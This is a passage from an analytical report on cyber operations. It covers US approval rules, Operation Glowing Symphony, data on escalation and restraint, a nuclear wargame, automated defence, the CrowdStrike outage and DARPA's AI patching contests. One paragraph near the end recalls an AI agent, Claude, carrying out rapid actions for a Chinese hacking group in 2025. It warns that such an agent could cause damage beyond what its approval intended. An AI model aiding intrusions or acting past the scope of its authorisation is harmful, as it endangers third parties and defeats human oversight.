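This is pre-delegation, and it supports claim (b), about authority to strike back. However, the provision gave that authority to a cabinet member rather than to a duty officer or a program. It also covered only emergency actions that were reasonably likely not to have significant consequences, such as retaliation against the United States. An operation that needed the president's approval because it might provoke Russia, for example, still needed it in an emergency. The provision seems mainly to have waived the approval required for defensive operations with effects inside the United States.

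No public record shows that anyone has used the provision. The directive ordered officials to prepare procedures and exercises for it, but these have not been made public, so some of the authority may have moved further down the chain of command without this being publicly known.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

By 2016 American aircraft had been bombing Islamic State for two years, and Cyber Command planned to disrupt the group's online propaganda and recruitment. In *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, Martelle (2018) used the released papers to reconstruct how the plan became an order.

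| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2016 | Cyber Command analyses the mission, over a year after the order to support the war |
| 5 May 2016 | Order to set up Joint Task Force Ares, the unit that will carry it out |
| 12 September 2016 | Concept of operations |
| 7 October 2016 | Review of progress in planning |
| 4 November 2016 | Agreed plan for notifications |
| 8 November 2016 | Authorisation |
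| 9 November 2016 | Operation order |
| 1 July 2017 | Message extending the operation |

The authorisation came six months after the order creating the task force and 57 days after the concept of operations. The disputes between agencies probably delayed the operation by less than 57 days, since planning continued at the same time, though some agencies may have seen earlier drafts. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, a Wall Street Journal report on the papers, could not determine how long the delay was.

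The agencies' objections are blacked out in the papers, but former officials have described some of them. According to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*, which draws on earlier reporting by The Washington Post, the FBI and the CIA opposed attacking Islamic State's networks in some 35 countries without first telling the governments there. Other agencies feared losing foreign police forces' help against terrorism. Volz's sources recall a heated cabinet argument over whether to notify Germany. They also recall a dispute between those who wanted to keep reading Islamic State's communications and those who wanted to shut them down, which one source called "a classic debate of collect vs. destroy".

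When Cyber Command's commander could not resolve objections to the operation, he took them to the defence secretary, a procedure that nobody seems to have used before. A series of Deputies and Principals meetings followed, and the planners changed the operation before the defence secretary approved it. The former official who described the debate told Volz that it had been about the operation's scope, not whether to go ahead.

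Inexperience added to the delay. Some agencies struggled to produce the political-military assessments on time. In its after-action notes, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) called the deconfliction procedures "too immature". Targets also went through a second vetting after the military command approved them. Practice would probably have shortened these steps without any change in who had to approve operations.

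The operation apparently began within about a day of the defence secretary's approval. One complaint in the after-action notes is that at 1 pm on 9 November, the day after the authorisation, the teams were working from version 13 of the mission checklist when version 14 already existed.

The delay's effect on the operation is hard to judge. The 30-day assessment states that the time spent negotiating prevented Cyber Command from doing something as originally designed, but the details are redacted. It also concludes that the compromise respected the agencies' interests and still let the operation achieve the desired effect at the right time. Martelle cites research showing that English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped after November 2016 and did not recover. The Defense Post points out that coalition forces were also gaining ground and carrying out more air strikes then, so the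 operation may not have caused the drop.

Islamic State was publishing propaganda every day, so settling the argument in one week instead of several would have helped. A machine-speed decision would have brought almost no further benefit, as with the Chinese thefts of company secrets.

### What changed in 2018

Current and former officials told Volz that the Trump administration overhauled the rules partly out of frustration over Glowing Symphony. In August 2018 National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 replaced Obama's directive. Corn quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, as saying that the memorandum provides for delegating "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Corn adds that the official who receives the authority also runs the consultation, which the National Security Council used to run.

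In the arithmetic above, six in ten proposals might still meet an objection, but one person could now overrule it the same afternoon. That person probably also wants the operation to go ahead. The public does not know whether the memorandum provides for an appeal or which operations it reserves for the president.

Congress removed another obstacle that month. American law has special rules for covert action, in which the government hides its role, and by long-standing policy only the CIA carries it out. Other agencies had argued that these rules might cover secret military cyber operations. Section 1632 of the 2019 defence authorisation act exempted such operations by classing them as traditional military activities. The legislators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations" over the question.

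The new rules accompanied a new strategy, "defend forward", under which American operators try to disrupt attackers in foreign networks before an attack reaches the United States. Cyber Command calls its version persistent engagement, in which its teams stay in continuous contact with adversaries. In *Ten Years In* (Schneider, Goldman and Warner, 2020), a collection of essays on American cyber strategy, General Paul Nakasone describes the change as one from a "response force" to a "persistence force". *Ten Years In* explains that holding teams in reserve and responding after an attack had not stopped adversaries who were constantly active but stayed below the level of armed conflict.

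This argument for delegation differs from the one officials made around 2010, which was about a single very fast attack. Persistent engagement involves many small operations, and a system that sends disputes to the cabinet cannot handle hundreds of them, even if none is urgent.

### Whether the review was worth the time

Corn mainly argues that failing to decide is itself a decision, and that the old rules allowed agencies to make it without answering for it. He wants one accountable official to decide, with the others advising. General Stephen Townsend, who had led the coalition against Islamic State, was concerned about speed. After a joint operation in which cyber capabilities helped to find and destroy a command post, he said that it had worked but would have been too slow to succeed against Russia or China.

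Some of Corn's examples don't support his argument very well. He cites the SolarWinds breach, the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, as evidence of how insecure the country still was. He acknowledges that this insecurity has several causes, but he draws lessons from it about the harm done by delay. All three attacks happened after the 2018 changes. In the SolarWinds case, the harmful delay was in detecting the breach, and faster approval would not have shortened it.

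Corn also contrasts past deliberations, which took months or years, with future exchanges between automated programs, whose decision loops he expects to last nanoseconds. Delegating authority from the White House to the Pentagon can shorten approval from months to days, but neither a president nor a defence secretary can decide in nanoseconds.

Former officials who had taken part in the Glowing Symphony debates told Volz that an operation of that size needed those debates because it raised new legal and policy questions. Mitchell (2018) reported in *Mixed views as Trump scraps Obama order on offensive cyber actions* that the change of rules also worried industry sources and veterans of the Obama administration. Even Cyber Command, which asked in its assessment for a quicker way to settle objections, recommended that the government test the procedures in further operations before it considered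 delegating more authority.

Edward Cardon and Charles Harry (2026) make a newer argument for caution in *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations*. Cardon is a retired general who helped to set up Task Force Ares, so he is unlikely to be biased against offensive operations. He and Harry point out that a cyber attack often uses up the access that made it possible, so a commander who strikes at the first opportunity may no longer have that access when it matters more. They would delegate many decisions to avoid losing brief opportunities, but keep at a higher level those that could affect civilian systems, expose sensitive capabilities or change the course of escalation.

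Whether review is worth the delay depends largely on how often it catches a serious mistake that one responsible official would have missed. There is no public count of such cases, partly because operations that officials cancel or narrow rarely become public. The opportunities lost through delay are mostly secret as well. Review delayed Glowing Symphony by a few weeks, but it changed the operation and probably spared some allies an unpleasant surprise.

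### Faster people or machines?

The public evidence suggests that the 2018 changes let people decide faster and did not hand decisions to machines. Ney described how authority was delegated to the defence secretary. In 2019 a White House official called the new framework much quicker than the old one and said it gave more authority "to the people who need to actually make those decisions" (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*). The first well-known operations under the new approach protected the 2018 midterm elections, whose date was known years in advance.

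Cyber Command has become busier. It carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 22 a day, and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command both defends and attacks, and the total does not show how many missions were offensive. It also does not show whether a commander approved each mission or issued a standing order for many.

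In the biggest recent operations, people approved the cyber attacks as part of a larger plan. Senator Roger Wicker said planners had included cyber effects from the beginning in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 2026 war with Iran (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026)). Obama's directive had already allowed commanders to use cyber operations that were part of a military action the president had approved. In such cases the hard decision is whether to go to war, and approving the cyber operation adds little time.

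### The rules in late 2026

In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the Trump administration warns that American responses will not be confined to cyberspace, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). General Joshua Rudd, who now leads Cyber Command, told senators that the strategy gives cyber forces "additional operational latitude" (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). His written statement does not specify what they may now do that they could not before.

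The command's reorganisation, Cyber Command 2.0, is mainly about recruiting, training and keeping specialists, and about giving the command more say over its forces. The Biden administration approved the original plan in late 2024, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then cut the time for working out the details, as The Record's *Pentagon fast-tracks 'Cyber Command 2.0' review, requests authorities wish list* (2025) reported. Hegseth approved the overhaul in autumn 2025. It may relieve the shortage of skilled people that Neslony blames for slow operations, but it does not change who has to approve an attack.

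The clearest new rules cover operations against criminals. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum the president issued in August, lets vetted American companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups under government supervision. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme and must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it.

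| Rules | Who can approve | What they must refer upwards | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 20 (2012) | The agency in charge, after consulting others | Likely deaths, serious damage, retaliation, or harm to foreign policy or the economy | Leaked text |
| Memorandum 13 (2018) | The defence secretary, within delegated limits | Unknown | Officials' descriptions |
| August 2026 memorandum, for criminal groups only | Two programme directors, after consulting each other | Likely deaths or serious injuries, or a use of force under international law | Published text with a classified annex |

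The 2026 memorandum keeps a person in the loop for every operation, so it does not grant machine-speed authority. Wiley, another law firm, finds in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that the memorandum's approval process resembles the one in Memorandum 13. But the two directors can approve operations that would have gone to the president under Obama's directive, such as one likely to damage relations with an ally without injuring anyone. Other departments still check for conflicts with their own work, under partly secret procedures.

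The memorandum also tells officials to assume that a criminal group is not part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This avoids months of attribution work but risks attacking a group that a government controls. Rudd told senators that the Kremlin encourages, or at least tolerates, criminals who indirectly serve its purposes, so Moscow might take an attack on one of these groups more seriously than Washington intended.

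AI could weaken this buffer without any change in the rules. Rudd reported that Cyber Command uses AI in detecting and exploiting targets and in command and control, and that some of its pilot projects already affect operations. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told the House that AI would automate "lower risk" work so people could concentrate on specialised tasks (Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). Neither official said which work counts as lower risk. The August memorandum also calls for officials to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, although the directors must still approve each operation.

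An official approves a plan, and people or software then carry out the steps. When people typed the commands, if they found something unexpected, such as a hospital's records on the target server, they could stop and ask what to do. An AI agent that performs several actions a second, as Claude did for the Chinese group in 2025, could do a lot of damage under a valid approval before anyone noticed that the plan no longer fitted the situation. The official would take as long as before to approve the plan, but the approval would cover much more.

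## Restraint in crises: why fast attacks did not produce fast escalation

Approval procedures can explain why a government takes weeks to strike back, but not why it so often decides to do so little. After the Sony hack, NotPetya and SolarWinds, American officials knew who was responsible and had the means to do far more, but they chose sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that no state was then known to have answered another state's cyber attack with physical force. The main exception it cites is Israel's strike on a building that Hamas hackers were using. Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave enough warning that the building was empty when it was hit.

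This record is evidence against the second half of claim (c), that cyber crises would escalate. Whether the restraint will last depends on what caused it.

### Three possible causes

One explanation is that most cyber attacks do damage that victims can repair, as Ukrainian engineers did when they closed the breakers by hand. Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that an attack over the internet rarely changes the balance of power unless the attacker follows it with physical force while the victim is still weakened. If governments held back for this reason, their response should depend on how much lasting damage an attack does, whatever the weapon. A cyber attack that crippled an army should then bring much the same response as a bombing raid with the same effect.

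Secrecy may also explain the restraint. A government that discovers an attack before the public does can ignore it or retaliate quietly, and the attacker can tolerate quiet retaliation without looking weak. If so, governments should respond more strongly once voters know about an attack.

Or governments may have fallen into the habit of treating software attacks as less than armed force, much as they treat spying. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think that constant contact between rival cyber forces helps clarify which behaviour is acceptable, according to Lawfare. If habit is the cause, governments should respond more mildly to damage done by software than to the same damage done by other means. The habit could also break down quickly, because each side keeps to it only while it expects the other to.

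Secrecy does not seem to have been the main cause of restraint, because the United States held back over Sony and NotPetya even after publicly naming the attackers. Secrecy may have mattered more in cases such as the Obama administration's attempts to sabotage North Korea's missile tests, which did not lead to escalation either.

### Rival states' attacks, 2000 to 2016

*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) analysed 272 cyber operations between rival states. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions such as flooding a website with traffic, and 35 tried to damage or destroy part of a network. The data include each operation's severity from 0 to 10, where 7 or more means sustained national damage and deaths, and the victim's harshest cyber response within a year.

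In 184 cases, or 68 per cent, the victim made no cyber response. The table compares the other 88 responses with the attacks that they answered. (The article's text gives 89.)

| Severity of attack | Operations | No cyber response | Milder response | Equal response | Harsher response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
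| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 272 | 184 | 19 | 39 | 30 |

Valeriano and Jensen write that responses were rarely more severe than the original attack, and only 30 of the 272 operations drew a more severe cyber response. But when governments did respond in cyberspace, their response was more severe about a third of the time.

Most of these harsher responses were to minor harassment. Of the 67 attacks rated 4 or above, only one drew a harsher response. The scale exaggerates this pattern, because a government can hardly respond to a level 1 attack with anything milder. Nothing in the data rated above 6, so a government would have had to do something unprecedented to outdo a level 6 attack.

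Victims responded in cyberspace to 17 of the 35 attacks meant to damage networks, or 49 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of the espionage operations. This difference is consistent with governments reacting to harm, but it is equally consistent with their long habit of tolerating spying.

The data cannot show whether a response took an hour or eleven months, but 25 of the 35 responses rated 4 or higher were American operations against persistent Russian and Chinese hackers. Valeriano and Jensen describe the Americans as waiting inside the rival's networks and collecting intelligence before they struck at a specific threat, which is much slower than retaliating at machine speed.

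Attackers also had little to gain by escalating. They seem to have won even a temporary political concession in only 11 of the operations, and in all 11 they were also using other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

### The same damage by different means

Testing whether restraint comes from habit or from harm small enough to absorb requires comparing different weapons that do the same damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider did this in survey experiments with members of the American public, published in 2019 as *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. The kinds of damage they used included the destruction of a power plant. Healey and Jervis report that respondents considered a cyber attack less severe than a physical attack with the same impact and were considerably less willing to retaliate with force.

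If people cared only about the harm, the weapon should have made no difference. Secrecy doesn't explain the result either, because the respondents knew about the attack. So this is fairly good evidence for habit, though some respondents may have assumed that a plant wrecked by software would be easier to repair. The respondents also had no forces to command and had not lost power themselves, so a president under attack might feel differently.

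Kreps and Schneider call the gap between cyber attacks and physical force a firebreak, because it may stop a conflict from spreading from one to the other. Healey and Jervis find the same gap worrying, because if Americans will not take even a destructive cyber attack very seriously, a rival may be more tempted to launch one.

Both readings can be right. If restraint halves the chance that any one attack leads to war but also prompts attackers to launch three times as many attacks, the overall risk rises by about half. Nobody has measured how much restraint encourages attackers, so it is still unclear whether restraint makes war less likely overall.

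### A wargame with vulnerable nuclear forces

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, which tested what happens when a cyber attack threatens something a government cannot risk losing. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

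Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. For each scenario, each team wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions. Nobody played the enemy, and the second scenario was the same whatever a team had done in the first, so the researchers could compare teams directly.

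The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither, and varied nothing else. An exploit was a way into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching its weapons for a while. A vulnerability meant that Other State could probably do the same to the team, and nobody knew how to prevent it. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be. If even this weapon had not changed what teams did, a weaker one presumably would not have either.

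| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and every team that used them in the second had an exploit. Many scholars had expected the danger to come from the vulnerable teams, which might fire their nuclear weapons before a cyber attack disabled them.

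These percentages represent only a few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is six teams and 11 per cent is three. If exploits had made no difference, each of those nine teams would have had an even chance of having one, and the chance that all nine did would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the link between exploits and nuclear use, but it could easily explain the difference between six teams and three.

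Players seem to have trusted the exploit too much. Their handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players relied on the exploit and often played down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four left it out. Gartzke's argument also applies in this more dangerous setting. A cyber attack whose effects soon wear off is easier for its victim to tolerate in peacetime, but in a war it gives the attacker a reason to follow up quickly.

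Having a vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. But other vulnerable teams turned to pre-delegation or automation. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State either used its own or successfully attacked the command system, and planned to tell Other State so. Another wanted to make its nuclear command autonomous. A third planned to emphasise "dead hand" orders, which tell forces to retaliate even if they lose contact with their leaders. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams chose such measures, but give examples rather than a count.

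This is the mechanism behind claim (b), on authority to strike back, but here it appeared in the control of nuclear weapons and had little to do with speed. The players had about three hours for both scenarios, and their handouts contained no warning of an attack that would be over in seconds. They delegated authority because a cyber attack might leave them unable to use it later, which was also one of Eisenhower's reasons in 1957.

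The team that delegated authority to its commanders risked nuclear war. A commander who found an intruder in the nuclear command system might have had to decide whether the intruder was spying or starting an attack, and could have decided wrongly.

A game with one move and no opponent can't show how often real cabinets would act this way. It is better evidence of what tempts people to attack, and in this game having a cyber weapon tempted them more than fearing one did.

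### When cyber attacks calm a crisis and when they worsen it

Healey and Jervis think that whether cyber operations cause escalation depends on the political situation. In relative peace, or when both sides badly want to limit a conflict, they expect a cyber operation to relieve pressure by letting a leader act without killing anyone.

In June 2019, Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence. It is unclear whether having a cyber option prevented the air strikes, since Trump's concern was casualties and he might have cancelled them anyway, but it may have made cancelling them easier to defend.

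The same weapons can make matters worse in three ways. Rivals who attack increasingly important systems may misjudge what the victim will tolerate and start a crisis. In a crisis that began over something else, leaders may take risks in cyberspace that they would normally avoid. Once war looks likely, each side has a reason to use its cyber weapons first. Healey and Jervis call this last danger the escalation inversion, because operations that normally relieve pressure would then add to it.

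An attacker who expects war may strike first, while its access to the enemy's network still works, because that access takes a long time to gain and is easily lost. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official whom Healey and Jervis quote, calls the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous".

Healey and Jervis also argue that cyber conflict has been intensifying for decades. The American military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, and attacks that once seemed reckless had become routine. They concede that few incidents can be proven to be retaliation for earlier ones. Larger forces and more attacks don't show that anyone has become more willing to risk a war, though they create more chances for a mistake.

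Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, borrow two ideas from control theory, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Gain is the size of the reaction relative to whatever set it off. Suppose each attack provokes g further attacks on average. If g is below 1, a single attack eventually leads to

g + g² + g³ + … = g / (1 − g)

further attacks. Valeriano and Jensen's 88 responses to 272 operations would put g at about 0.32, so each attack would lead to about half an attack more. If g rose to 0.9, it would lead to nine, and at 1 or above the exchange would not die out by itself. This is only an illustration, since the data record at most one response per operation and do not follow chains of retaliation. It does suggest how a crisis could become much worse even if both sides became only somewhat readier to respond.

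Healey and Singh think that long lags before a reaction becomes visible make escalation more likely, which is a problem for the view that slow responses keep the peace. A government that suffers retaliation long after its own attack may not recognise it as retaliation. The attacks on American banks began a year and a half after the discovery of Stuxnet, and an official who did not know about the American role in Stuxnet could easily have thought them unprovoked.

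Healey and Jervis estimate that perhaps a few dozen people in the US government know both everything it is doing to a particular rival and everything the rival is doing to it. Because of this secrecy, everyone else sees mainly the rival's attacks. Secrecy may help leaders avoid a public confrontation, but it may also lead their own officials to believe that the other side started it.

### What the record leaves out

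The evidence for restraint comes mostly from calm times. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) points out that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Major powers also mostly avoided fighting each other by any means in the decades after the Cold War, so their restraint in cyberspace may have been part of that general caution and could disappear with it.

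Secret cases are also missing, and Healey (2025) writes in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?* that many of the worst incidents remain classified. If victims had secretly answered half of the 184 operations that seem to have drawn no cyber response, the response rate would be 66 per cent instead of 32. Missing cases weaken the claim that cyber attacks have not led to war less, because a government can't easily hide an air strike, though it could hide the reason for one.

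Even with no cases missing, the record would be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that none of the 272 operations led to an armed response, but that each had carried an independent 1 per cent risk of one. The chance of getting through all of them would have been

0.99²⁷² ≈ 0.065

or about one in 15. Only 15 operations rated 5 or 6. If each of those had carried a 15 per cent risk, there would still have been about a 9 per cent chance that none led to an armed response. The data are therefore good evidence that ordinary cyber operations rarely cause wars, but they can't rule out a substantial risk from the most serious ones.

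Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a harder test of restraint. Two weeks after it began, when many people feared a nuclear confrontation between Russia and the West, Healey (2022) warned in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* that cyber conflict might escalate to war. Western governments responded to the Viasat attack with a public accusation. Poland, a NATO member, did the same after the attacks on its energy sites in December 2025. Restraint between Russia and NATO thus held under much greater tension than in most of the years Valeriano and Jensen studied. But neither attack did lasting damage on a national scale, so these cases do not show whether the habit of restraint would hold if the harm were too great to absorb.

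Russia had little reason to hold back in cyberspace inside Ukraine once it was bombing cities. Healey and Singh conclude that states do not always want to keep their cyber operations below the level of armed conflict and that some of the earlier restraint depended on circumstances. The war can't show whether a cyber attack would have started the fighting, because the fighting was already under way.

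The conflicts with Iran have the same limitation. Healey suggested in February 2025 that if the United States and Israel attacked Iran, cyber operations might become more intense than anything seen before. The United States struck Iran later that year and went to war with it in 2026, but both times the cyber operations supported a decision to use force, so they are little evidence of whether a cyber attack alone would lead a country to use force. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States and China would both have them, and each might fear for its command systems, as the players in the wargame did.

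## Automated defence: the decisions that were handed to machines

Governments kept people in charge of decisions about retaliation but, like companies and private users, left much of the routine defence of their networks to software. Claim (a), that defenders would have to automate, largely came true here. A large organisation's security software blocks messages, files and connections all day, and its staff look at only a small fraction of them, usually afterwards.

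### What software does without asking

Spam filters are the most familiar case. A filter scores each incoming email on features such as the sender's record and the links in the text, then moves anything above a set score to a junk folder. Nobody approves the move beforehand, but the recipient can retrieve the message.

Security software on individual computers treats programs in a similar way. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a product that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can stop a malicious program or block a harmful file as it is being written to disk. It loads early when the computer starts, so that malware can't easily load first. Software of this kind blocked the wiping program at the Polish heating plant in December 2025.

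When attackers flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, filters compare the traffic with the site's normal pattern and drop or slow whatever doesn't fit. If security software finds signs of an intruder on a laptop, it can cut every connection except the one to the security team. The intruder then can't move on to other computers, and staff can still examine the laptop and reconnect it. Automatic updates deliver new code or new descriptions of attacks, often without anyone at the receiving end approving each one.

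Defenders take these actions on their own network, or on equipment that its owner lets them manage. Each action normally affects one message, connection or computer, and staff can usually undo it quickly. Defenders also don't need to identify the attacker. A spam filter, for example, works equally well whoever sent the message. Feaver and Geers expected any pre-delegated cyber authority to be mainly defensive for similar reasons. Automatic updates fit this description least well, because a single update can reach millions of computers.

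### When to let software act alone

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss if a real attack continues while the software waits for a person, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting costs pL on average, and acting at once costs (1 − p)F. Automation therefore pays when

pL > (1 − p)F

Suppose that only 2 per cent of alarms are real and that waiting would cost $500,000 when one is. Wrongly isolating a computer might cost $5,000 in lost work, and striking back at the wrong party might cost $10 million. These figures are invented, but the costs of the two mistakes are so far apart that the exact numbers hardly matter.

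| Action | Cost of a mistake, F | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting at once | Automate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the computer | $5,000 | $10,000 | $4,900 | 1% |
| Strike back | $10 million | $10,000 | $9.8 million | 95% |

Solving the inequality for p gives the last column, F / (L + F). Isolation is worth automating even though 49 alarms in 50 are false, because those 49 mistakes would cost $245,000, less than the $500,000 the one real attack would have cost.

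An automatic counterstrike would need an alarm that is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was about that certain of Russia's responsibility for NotPetya when ministers accused Russia, months after the attack. Even this calculation makes counterstrikes look better than they are, because p has to be the chance both that the alarm is real and that the target is the attacker. The strike also has to stop the damage, because L should include only losses that acting would avoid.

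L varies greatly between attacks. A ten-minute delay allows a lot of damage from a worm that doubles every few seconds, while a spy who has been reading email for months will do little extra harm in a few more hours. The rule can also greatly understate F, because it treats each alarm as a separate decision. If the same program makes the same mistake on every computer at once, the staff who should repair the damage may not have a working computer either.

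### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file of new detection patterns. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company withdrew the file at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That is about 100,000 a minute, and over a hundred times as many machines as Slammer infected.

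CrowdStrike had made the mistake five months earlier, in February, when it added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and all the earlier files accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it.

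One of the new patterns in July required a particular value in the 21st entry of a list that had only 20. When the software tried to read that entry, it reached into memory beyond the end of the list. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes alone, but this one was running in the kernel, so it crashed Windows too.

An automated check had approved the file because it tested the new patterns against the definition with 21 fields. CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout by sending the update to a few machines and waiting to see what happened before sending it to the rest. If it had started with 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 80,000 machines. Waiting would have done little harm, because the file was meant to collect data, not to stop an attack in progress. L was small and F was huge, so the automation rule would have favoured the delay.

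CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts and let customers choose when and where to install such files. It also added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update after 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer, with about 99 per cent of the affected product's installations back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Staff had to repair many computers by hand, because a machine that crashes while starting up may not run long enough to download a correction.

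### Why defenders sometimes watch an intruder

Acting immediately can be a mistake even when the alarm is real. Bejtlich's history of the Texas A&M break-ins showed what defenders can learn by waiting. In TaoSecurity's *Brainwashed by The Cult of the Quick*, he argues that, as a general rule, defenders should contain an intruder as fast as possible, but only after establishing, as well as they can, how far the intruder has got.

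If an intruder controls twelve computers and the defenders know of one, isolating that one leaves the intruder with eleven and a warning to hide better. The problem is worse if the intruder controls the servers that check everyone's passwords, because they can then log back in almost anywhere. Bejtlich thinks teams that usually learn of intrusions from outsiders are badly placed to act quickly, because they probably can't find the other computers the intruder controls.

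How long a security team can watch before acting depends on the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others, who may lock the victim's files for ransom. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Locking the files can take longer than that, but a security team can no longer count on having several hours to respond.

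Spies behave very differently. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before anyone found them, so one more day of watching adds less than 1 per cent to their time inside. Some stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so watching the intruders may be the only way left to learn what they are after.

At the first alarm, defenders often don't know which kind of intruder they have. A reasonable compromise is to let software isolate a computer as soon as something starts encrypting or wiping files, but have a person review subtler signs before it acts. This requires the organisation to notice those signs. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent a year earlier. In the rest, outsiders told them.

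### Machines that repair software

Blocking an attack leaves the flaw in place, so the next step in automation was to have machines repair the software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in 2016 with its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computers, working without human help, had to find and patch flaws in their own programs while attacking one another's. The programs were small and ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA built for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a hacking competition against human teams and finished last.

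DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, came much closer to ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes how teams built autonomous systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm that won $3 million for second place, reports that the organisers scored the systems on speed and accuracy and prohibited human interaction during the contest.

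The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA later gave higher rates of 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. These higher rates match 54 and 43 out of 63, so the agency probably dropped seven of the planted flaws from its count.

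The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. The gap is serious because much of the world's basic software, including the core of Linux, is written in C.

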